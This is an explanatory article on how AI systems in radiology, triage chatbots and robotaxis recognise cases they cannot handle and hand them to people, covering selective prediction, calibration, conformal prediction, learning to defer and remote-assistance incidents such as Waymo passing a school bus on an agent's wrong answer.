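*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a study at several centres, found that software could identify half of the normal images at a setting the researchers judged clinically acceptable, while remaining very sensitive to urgent and critical findings. Only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so this could save about 15% of the reporting work, which is within the 8% to 17% estimated in earlier studies. An earlier study by Plesner and colleagues, with somewhat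 older patients, had a similar share of normal images (28%).

How much work the software saves depends heavily on where the X-rays come from. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, sampled 522 X-rays requested by general practitioners and outpatient clinics at one trust in England's National Health Service. Two radiologists agreed that 458 of them, or 88%, were normal. If software picked out half of the normal X-rays there too, it would handle 44% of the total. A hospital might therefore get more from the software by using it only for these referrals and leaving the X-rays of its sicker inpatients to radiologists.

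Those referrals also make the software's safety harder to measure. Kumar and colleagues, several of whom worked for the software's maker, used the share of all-clears that were correct as their main measure. A program that called every image normal would have scored 88% on it. The sample contained only 64 abnormal images, so by the rule of three, even a program that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of nearly 5%.

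Both studies estimate what software could take over. A hospital that sends out reports no radiologist has read would also need to find out what happens to patients whose disease the software missed. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) still ask of Britain, "can we take the human out of the loop?"

### Single tasks in surgery

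Autonomous surgery is at a much earlier stage. *SRT-H* (Kim et al., *Science Robotics*, 2025) describes a layered system in which a surgical robot learns by imitating demonstrations and follows instructions in words. Research since then has continued to work on small parts of an operation. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested whether a robot could help a surgeon by following the suture, and concluded that this was feasible. *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (2026) addresses how to locate a thread so that a robot can handle it. A robot that can do one of these tasks still needs a surgeon for the rest of the operation.

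### Floodwater and smoke

Detecting a dangerous condition doesn't help unless the system also responds correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. The water swept the car into a creek. The report describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to "slow but not stop" for such water, and leaves the space for its cause blank.

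Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and had already applied the new limits, so no private owners had to bring cars in. The limits were temporary while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo later restricted freeway driving similarly after the problem described in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

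The new limits failed in Atlanta a month later. On 20 May, heavy rain and blocked drains flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that Waymo's other internal triggers had not taken effect either, and an empty car got stuck in the water. Elsewhere in the city, a videographer for the newspaper AJC (2026) took two and a half hours to make a normally 20-minute journey as a passenger because her car got stuck three times. The flood also submerged several ordinary vehicles, so human judgment did not guarantee a dry route.

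A citywide alert can arrive too late for a street that floods in minutes. Closing the service at that point prevents new trips, but a car already carrying someone still needs a safe route or a safe place to stop. The car must therefore be able to handle some conditions outside its limits, at least long enough to get away from them.

On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle approached a fire hidden by heavy smoke, at a scene without traffic cones. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed, and emergency crews then put cones across two of the three lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed, says that the software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. A rule against entering smoky fire scenes would not have been enough, because the vehicle also needed a way to detect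 that it was approaching one.

Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. It then released a software update to its vehicles on public roads on 15 July and filed the recall of 105 vehicles the next day. It told the regulator that it had found no other such event. Yet NHTSA's administrator had recently written that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Both statements can be true, because a small fleet might meet an unmarked fire behind thick smoke only once, but any city fleet will regularly meet fire engines, ambulances and closed lanes.

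### The cost of narrower limits

After the Atlanta flood, Waymo suspended service widely to avoid a repeat. By 21 May it had stopped carrying passengers in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston as well as San Antonio, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service in San Antonio did not resume until September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that it returned with a few dozen cars, alerts that react faster to changing weather and, according to the company, software that detects floodwater better.

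The first restrictions often prevent the most errors per trip given up. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips a year with 20 serious errors, and 10 of those errors happen on the 20,000 trips in heavy rain. If the operator stops driving in heavy rain, it loses 2% of its trips and halves its errors. If 5 of the remaining 10 errors happen on 300,000 trips at night, then stopping at night as well would give up 15 times as many trips as the rain restriction did and prevent half as many errors.

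If robotaxis aren't allowed to operate in the rain, their passengers may drive themselves instead. The restriction then improves the fleet's safety record, but it makes the city safer only if those passengers drive more safely in the rain than the robotaxis would have.

Patients outside a program's limits also need a person's attention, and they may be harder than average to examine. In the 2018 eye trial, 48% of the people without a complete set of results had a clouded lens or one that the readers couldn't assess, compared with 10% of everyone else. Sending these patients to a specialist is safe only if they go, and Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

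Software could take over reading 15% of chest X-rays, which would be the normal images it found easiest to classify. Radiologists would still read the other 85%, including nearly all of the abnormal images. If normal images are quicker to read than abnormal ones, the software would save less than 15% of the radiologists' time.

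## Making the system recognise a case it cannot handle

Operating limits exclude only the rare situations that somebody foresaw and that an operator or clinic can detect in time. The software has to recognise the others itself, case by case, and request help. The basic method is much older than self-driving cars. Most of the difficulty is in finding a reliable sign that the software is about to be wrong.

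### A score and a threshold

In selective prediction, a model produces an answer and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for each case. If the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen, the software gives the answer. Otherwise, it passes the case to a person.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the standard way of choosing the threshold to a 1957 paper by Chow. Under Chow's rule, the software should pass a case on when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of asking. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an equivalent formula:

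answer only if the chance of being right > 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If a specialist's opinion costs £50 and a wrong answer causes £5,000 of harm, the software should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. If a wrong answer causes only £500 of harm, 90% is enough. For a car, the calculation should also include the risk of standing still in traffic while it waits for help.

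Hospitals can rarely quantify the harm of a missed disease, so developers often draw a risk-coverage curve instead. They sort the test cases from the highest confidence score to the lowest, then calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to 100%. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without passing them to a person. If the confidence scores are reliable, the error rate falls as coverage falls. As *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) explains, a developer can fix the error rate and look for the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest error rate.

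In some tasks, a model can decide only a modest share of cases. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that sort people by how urgently they need care. Given only a user's demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model could decide for about half of users whether they had an emergency, at a 5% error margin. An app would have to ask the other half more questions.

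Suppose a program handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. The hospital passes the 500 cases with the lowest confidence scores to specialists. If those 500 contain 80 of the errors, 20 remain among the other 9,500, and the error rate there is 0.21%. But if most of the errors have high confidence scores and the 500 cases contain only 20, 80 remain and the rate is 0.84%. Either way, coverage is 95% and the hospital pays for 500 specialist opinions. Picking 500 cases at random would catch about 5 errors and leave the rate at 1%.

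### Which mistakes a person can repair

Specialists also make mistakes, including on cases the program would have got right. Suppose they misjudge 10% of the cases the program would get wrong and 5% of those it would get right. The 10,000 cases then turn out as follows.

| Outcome | Scores catch 80 errors | Scores catch 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Asks rightly, and the specialist corrects the error | 72 | 18 |
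| Asks needlessly, and the specialist confirms the right answer | 399 | 456 |
| Asks and gets a wrong answer | 29 | 26 |
| Fails to ask | 20 | 80 |
| **Errors left** | **49** | **106** |

Asking for help halves the hospital's errors with the better scores but raises them from 100 to 106 with the worse ones.

Human backup works fully only when the software requests help at the right times and the person answers correctly. An unnecessary request usually only wastes time, but it also gives the person a chance to overrule a correct answer. Training, clearer displays or a second opinion can reduce wrong answers from people. The software can also check a person's reply against its own sensor data, but this doesn't always work. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker answered its query incorrectly.

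More or better staff can't correct errors in cases the system doesn't refer to them. Even perfect specialists would leave 20 errors in the first column and 80 in the second, because they never see those cases. Similarly, remote staff can't help a car that enters a freeway construction zone as if the lane were open, because it sends them no request.

### Scores that match how often the answer is right

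A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers with that score that are right. Of 1,000 answers with a score of 0.9, about 900 should be correct. Chow's rule needs calibrated scores because it compares them with costs. If a program's answers with a score of 0.99 are right only 80% of the time, the program will answer many cases that the rule would have sent to a specialist if the scores were calibrated.

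Developers can often correct a network's confidence scores after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on cases the network did not train on. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a program for cervical smears whose developers trained five versions and calibrated each with its own number. According to the paper, pooling scores from the five versions can change the measured performance appreciably. A clinic that installs an update should therefore check its old threshold before using it again.

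To be useful, the scores must be well calibrated, and they must also tend to be lower for errors than for correct answers. If a program is right 99% of the time and gives every case a score of 0.99, its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't help in choosing which cases to pass on.

Chatbots can overstate their confidence and fail to flag the cases they get wrong. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each of 15 chatbots 112 messages based on invented psychiatric cases and asked how soon the person needed care. The chatbots chose the intended level of urgency in about 53% of trials but rated their confidence as high in 95.6%. The high-confidence trials included all 23 in which a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent than it was, so a clinic that reviewed only the answers below high confidence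 would have caught none of these errors. However, the chatbots gave these ratings in words, and a score calculated from a model's internal probabilities might have done better.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Developers calibrate a program's confidence score on the kinds of cases they have, so the score may be meaningless for other kinds of input, which engineers call out-of-distribution. A program that sorts skin lesions into three categories will usually divide its probability among those three even when given a photograph of a carpet, and it may assign nearly all of the probability to one category.

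An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the training data. One type uses a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers. It measures how far a new image's list is from those of the training images, and alerts a person if the distance is too great.

*CHASE* (2026) points out that a single confidence score can't show whether the problem is an ordinary error, a mismatch with the training data or a lack of evidence. These problems need different remedies. A second reader may resolve an ambiguous image, but a blurred one needs retaking, which is why LumineticsCore checks image quality before grading.

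In driving, researchers are testing detectors that mark the unusual parts of a camera image. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on AnoVox, a large set of artificial road scenes. The detectors need no list of possible hazards, so they could in principle mark an obstacle that nobody had thought of. Genilotti and colleagues conclude that the approach transfers well to road scenes, but artificial scenes are weaker evidence than real streets. They also suggest using the marks to direct a driver's attention. A robotaxi has no driver, so its software would have to decide whether to stop for a marked object.

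If a car analyses ten images a second and its detector wrongly flags one ordinary image in 1,000, it will raise 36 false alarms an hour. That is far more often than Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, which was about once every 200 miles, so a company could not send every such flag to its staff. It could require several flagged images in a row, but the system would then react later.

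How unusual a scene looks is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A pedestrian in an inflatable costume looks very unusual but is easy to avoid. A detector that examines parts of the image separately may find nothing unusual in Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a loose stop sign. In the San Antonio flood, Waymo's car detected the water and still drove on.

### A guarantee for ordinary cases

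Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Suppose a developer has 999 past cases with known diagnoses that the program did not train on. For each case, the developer scores how poorly the correct diagnosis fitted the program's output, such as by taking 1 minus the probability the program gave it. The developer then uses the 950th-lowest score as the cutoff.

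For a new patient, the program calculates the misfit score for each possible diagnosis and keeps those at or below the cutoff. If exactly one remains, the program can report it. If several remain, or none, a clinician takes the case.

The set will contain the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time. If the new patient is like the earlier ones, the misfit score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 950 of those places are within the cutoff. This holds even if the program is poor, though a poor program will produce larger sets and so pass on more cases. (Papers on the method call the 95% its "coverage", which is a different quantity from the share of cases a system handles alone.)

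The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order in which cases arrive carries no information about them. Unusual cases violate this assumption. For example, if a clinic buys a new camera, the correct diagnoses may fit the program's output worse than before, and far more than 5% of them may fall outside the cutoff.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all cases. If 1% of cases are unusual, the sets could miss the right answer in every one of them, contain it in 96% of the ordinary cases and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases the program answers alone. Suppose the sets miss the right answer in 500 of 10,000 cases, and 6,000 of the sets contain a single diagnosis. If all 500 misses are among those 6,000, 8.3% of the program's own answers are wrong.

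### Learning when a person would do better

A clinician may be no better than the software at a difficult case. In a method called learning to defer, developers therefore train a second model on past cases to predict whether the software or the clinician is more likely to be right about each new one. If the software is 90% likely to be right about an image and radiologists are right about 80% of similar images, the software handles it, even though its confidence is fairly low.

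The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. It uses an existing program's confidence scores to choose between the program's answer and the clinicians' usual process. On a large set of old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the screening programme's usual two readers, without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind described the settings as hypothetical. Because the test used stored cases, it doesn't show how radiologists would perform if they received only the harder ones.

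The system's design can greatly affect people's workload. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) gave the second model information about the first model's uncertainty. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the share of patients it passed to a person fell from 69% to 36% with no loss in F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

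A newer system for staging liver scarring divides the work between a program and a radiologist. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system cut the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%. The program was better than the radiologists at diagnosing early scarring but worse at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage.

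Most research on learning to defer uses simulated human answers, typically from a simulated expert that is wrong a certain share of the time. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real answers in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. They took 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, with and without an AI program's suggestions, and combined the radiologists' opinions into one.

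On this dataset, the program alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with its suggestions 92.3%. The usual form of learning to defer also reached 92.0%, no better than the program alone. Sun and colleagues then added a third choice, giving the radiologist the case together with the program's suggestion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a radiologist.

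That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the system could recognise an unusual patient. The best version reached 97.5% without using the X-ray image, and did equally well when given only which of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, it was judging. It had apparently learned which findings the program or the radiologists tend to get right. Adding general image features made it less accurate. The dataset is also small, and its "radiologist" is an average of several radiologists, so it doesn't represent any one radiologist working in a hospital.

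### Chatbots that miss emergencies

When somebody describes symptoms to a chatbot, it refers the case to a clinician by advising the person to see a doctor or go to hospital. If it wrongly advises waiting, no clinician learns of the case. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and doctors at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later.

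In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results or examination findings. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend's view that the symptoms were nothing serious. For each of the resulting 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers from clinical guidelines.

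ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of its 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. It recommended more care than they needed in 65% of its responses to patients who could have stayed at home, though it never sent any of them to the emergency department.

The 52% comes from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in another test of 128 messages about strokes, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. The study is good evidence of a serious weakness with those two illnesses, but the 52% is a poor estimate of the share of emergencies the chatbot misses in general.

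Some of its explanations mentioned the warning sign but discounted it. For an asthma patient, one response described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Detecting something unusual would not have helped here, because the error was in deciding what to do about it. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found a similar weakness in a general-purpose model, which repeatedly failed to give urgent advice when Japanese descriptions of symptoms included warning signs.

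A separate safeguard, a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line, was also unreliable. It appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts. For one patient it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of performance. The company also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it while work on its safety continued. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply, in effect, that real patients give less complete information than the written cases did, so ChatGPT Health is unlikely to perform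 better with them than it did in the test.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of OpenAI's objection by giving the original cases to six other leading models in several formats. On the four written emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages by choosing one letter.

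The scoring explains part of the difference. Many of the free answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scorers counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department at once. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they withdrew an earlier claim that the format alone caused the failures. Their results cast doubt on the 52% figure, but they don't show that the chatbot is safe.

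Longer conversations can also create new failures. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India with simulated users who replied over several turns. The chatbots identified emergencies, then withdrew the urgent advice as the conversation continued. A single-message test would have missed this. The developers corrected these failures before releasing the revised safeguards or expanding the services.

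Error rates differ widely between models and tasks. In the psychiatric test, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots underrated the urgency of 5.5% of emergencies, although 97% of all their errors overrated urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots with questions about breathing problems. On the high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These percentages are based on only 50 responses from each chatbot.

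Studies of triage tools in primary care are less alarming. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools recommended too little urgency in 2% to 17% of assessments and too much in 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported serious harm from the AI triage. The 17% figure came from a study of 877 assessments, and by the rule of three, finding no serious harm in that many assessments is still consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 290.

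## Sending a driving problem to remote staff

When a robotaxi requests help, a person who may be a thousand miles away has to understand the scene from its sensors and answer within seconds. Companies had described this work only in outline until February 2026, when Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven of them. His office published the replies together, starting with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and gave its own conclusions in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). The replies are unusually detailed, but the companies were writing to a critic and left out whatever they considered a trade secret.

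### From the question to the answer

Motional, whose remote staff work in Las Vegas, set out the steps most clearly in its letter to Markey. For example, if a car finds unusual traffic controls where it is about to pick up a passenger, it stops somewhere safe and sends a request that describes the situation and proposes a plan. The remote worker (usually called an agent) can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blockage. Like Waymo's, Motional's software checks any suggestion against its sensor readings before the car moves. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send someone to the car.

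According to Waymo's letter, a car may also send a question when more context would be useful, even if its software could confidently continue without an answer. Waymo passes the question to an available agent certified for that type of request. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve finding a path around an obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo claims that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Agents answer the rest within seconds on average, then return to a shared pool to await requests from other cars.

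Waymo gave Markey the example of a car that delayed taking an agent's suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities, also blocks expired commands, so an answer that arrives too late should not set a vehicle moving.

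Such checks work best against dangers that the sensors can detect, such as a cyclist in the path. They are weaker when the car relies on a remote agent to interpret a scene. If an agent wrongly answers that a police officer is waving the car through, the road ahead may well be clear, and the software may have no basis for rejecting the answer.

Companies also use the answers to improve their software. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now that its cars are better at changing lanes and avoiding things. This drop in share doesn't show how much less help the cars need overall. If they once made 90 requests about obstacles and 10 about everything else, the share would fall to 6% whether obstacle requests almost disappeared or stayed at 90 while the others grew to 1,410.

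### When nobody answers

All seven companies claim that their vehicles can stay safe without an answer from remote staff. Aurora's driverless lorries must be able to do so whatever the reason for not getting an answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car that loses contact can continue until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If one of Waymo's centres fails, another takes over its requests. Motional's cars try to reach a minimal risk condition if the connection drops partway through an exchange.

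Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without advice. The assumption is reasonable if the connection fails during ordinary driving, because the software can still drive. It is weaker if the car has already stopped because it can't work out how to continue. Losing the connection then prolongs the stop, which matters little in a car park but could be dangerous in a lane of fast traffic.

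Pulling over can itself cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

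Waymo's cars also pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. Waymo aims to alert its staff in about 100 milliseconds, but a person still needs time to look at the scene. The software must therefore make sure on its own that nobody is under the car before moving it.

### Distance, delay and licences

Latency is the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. It doesn't include the time the agent spends looking at the scene and deciding. The table combines the companies' letters with further answers they gave Markey's office.

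| Company | Can remote staff drive? | Where they work | Driving licence | One-way latency (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | US | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US | Not given |
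| Waymo | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | No | United States | US | Worst case 333 |

Latency is most dangerous when a person is driving remotely, because the driver sees the road late and the car receives each command late. At 30 miles an hour, a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction adds 4 metres to the distance the car travels before it starts to brake. It adds 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and only 27 centimetres at 2 miles an hour. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for advice.

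Waymo argues that latency depends less on physical distance than on the data's route through the network. Its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office correctly replies that latency from abroad is still two-thirds higher, but the difference is only a tenth of a second, while an agent takes seconds to answer. The total time from request to answer probably matters more, because a traffic light can change in those seconds. Waymo gave Markey only a vague average for that total time, and no worst case.

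Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a driving licence valid there, but Markey's office argues that such a licence is no substitute for passing an American driving test. Waymo trains these agents in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the United States. Both groups must pass a test for each type of request they handle. These tests could be better evidence of an agent's skill than a driving licence from either country, but Waymo gave Markey no results from them.

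Working conditions may also affect the answers agents give. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, but hurrying can make an agent's answers less correct. It withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return to live work.

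### How often the cars need help

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Markey had asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and the share in which a person's input changed what the vehicle was going to do. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests would be a poor way to judge its software, since the cars resolve most of them alone. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time, but gave no figures.

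May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting sessions, so their numbers would not be comparable. For example, Cruise confirmed in November 2023 that its cars began a remote session every four or five miles, while Waymo's Californian figures amount to about one stop every 200 miles. Cruise's count included sessions that its cars resolved before a person acted, so the two rates can't show how much less help Waymo's cars need. A regulator could solve this by defining what companies must count.

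Markey also asked about every crash or near miss in which remote staff had played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo treated the information as confidential. Five weeks earlier, one of its cars had passed a school bus on a remote agent's advice. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter, although two of its robotaxis had already crashed while remote staff were driving them.

### Tesla's remote drivers

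Tesla told Markey that its remote staff normally give advice or simple commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. They may drive the car directly only as a last resort. The car must be stopped or nearly stopped when they take over, the connection must be good enough, and the software limits their speed to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says it allows this because a stuck car may be in a bad position, and moving it remotely is quicker than waiting for an employee or the emergency services.

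Waymo has built a much narrower tool for a similar purpose. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla's crashes under remote driving became public gradually because the company at first withheld the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA. It released them in May 2026, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described two cases. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) added a third in July. By October, five of Tesla's 36 robotaxi crash reports involved remote driving, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote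 control*, which summarises later reporting by Electrek.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV, opposite a concrete mixer | 0.4 |
| August 2026 | Austin | Rubbish container in an alley | 1 |

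All five cars were moving slower than Tesla's 10 mph limit. The limit probably kept the damage small, but it could not prevent collisions in tight spaces. People can get hurt even at these speeds. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* notes that the safety monitor in the car that hit the fence reported minor injuries.

A later federal release contained 43 Tesla reports. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, still found only five crashes under remote driving. In two of them, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the driver-type field, so the only evidence of one was in the written description. Tesla reported its automated driving system as engaged in all five. NHTSA sorts crashes by the system that a company reports as engaged, so an analyst who didn't read the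 descriptions would miss two of the remote drivers and might blame the software for all five crashes.

The crash reports can't show how risky remote driving is. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the order described in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* only requires reports of "certain crashes", so a takeover that freed a car without damage need not appear. The share of takeovers that ended in a reported crash would be one in ten if Tesla's staff took over 50 times, but one in a thousand if they took over 5,000 times. Tesla doesn't disclose the number of takeovers, and Electrek had already warned in July that nobody could calculate a rate.

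Mileage isn't a good substitute. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives Tesla's figure of more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, but the remote staff presumably drove only a tiny part of that distance. They also took over in unusually awkward places, such as a dead end or an alley with a container on one side and a utility pole on the other, where a driver in the car might sometimes have hit something too. A remote driver also has a delayed picture, a limited view and no feeling of how the car is moving.

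Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This is expected, because their remote staff don't drive the cars. It does show that Waymo can run a much larger service than Tesla's without routine remote driving. However, some stuck cars may block the road for longer as a result, while they wait for someone to arrive.

### The school bus in Austin

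Shortly before eight on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, used video to help reconstruct what happened next. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is its preliminary account.

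An empty Waymo car coming toward the school bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

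The request for help made the outcome worse. The car had already stopped, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. The question was a good one because it was about the fact that mattered. Without an answer, though, the car might not have kept waiting, since Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. The company had recalled its software over the problem a month earlier.

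Markey's office used the case to challenge the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. The case is strong evidence against relying on that safeguard. The software could presumably check that no child or vehicle was in the car's path, but a clear path did not make it legal or safe to pass the bus. The software had sent the query because it could not reliably tell whether the signals were active, so it had little means of checking the answer it accepted.

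The office also asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines did not make this error. The NTSB has not reported what licence the agent held, what the agent could see or how long the answer took. Knowledge of American traffic law might not have helped, because the agent only had to say whether the signals were active. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so a human driver might not have stopped either.

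A wrong "Yes" to the car's question would have caused a short delay, whereas a wrong "No" could have killed a child. Waymo could therefore require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent wrongly answered "No" in 2% of such cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04% of them. In practice both agents would see the same pictures, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

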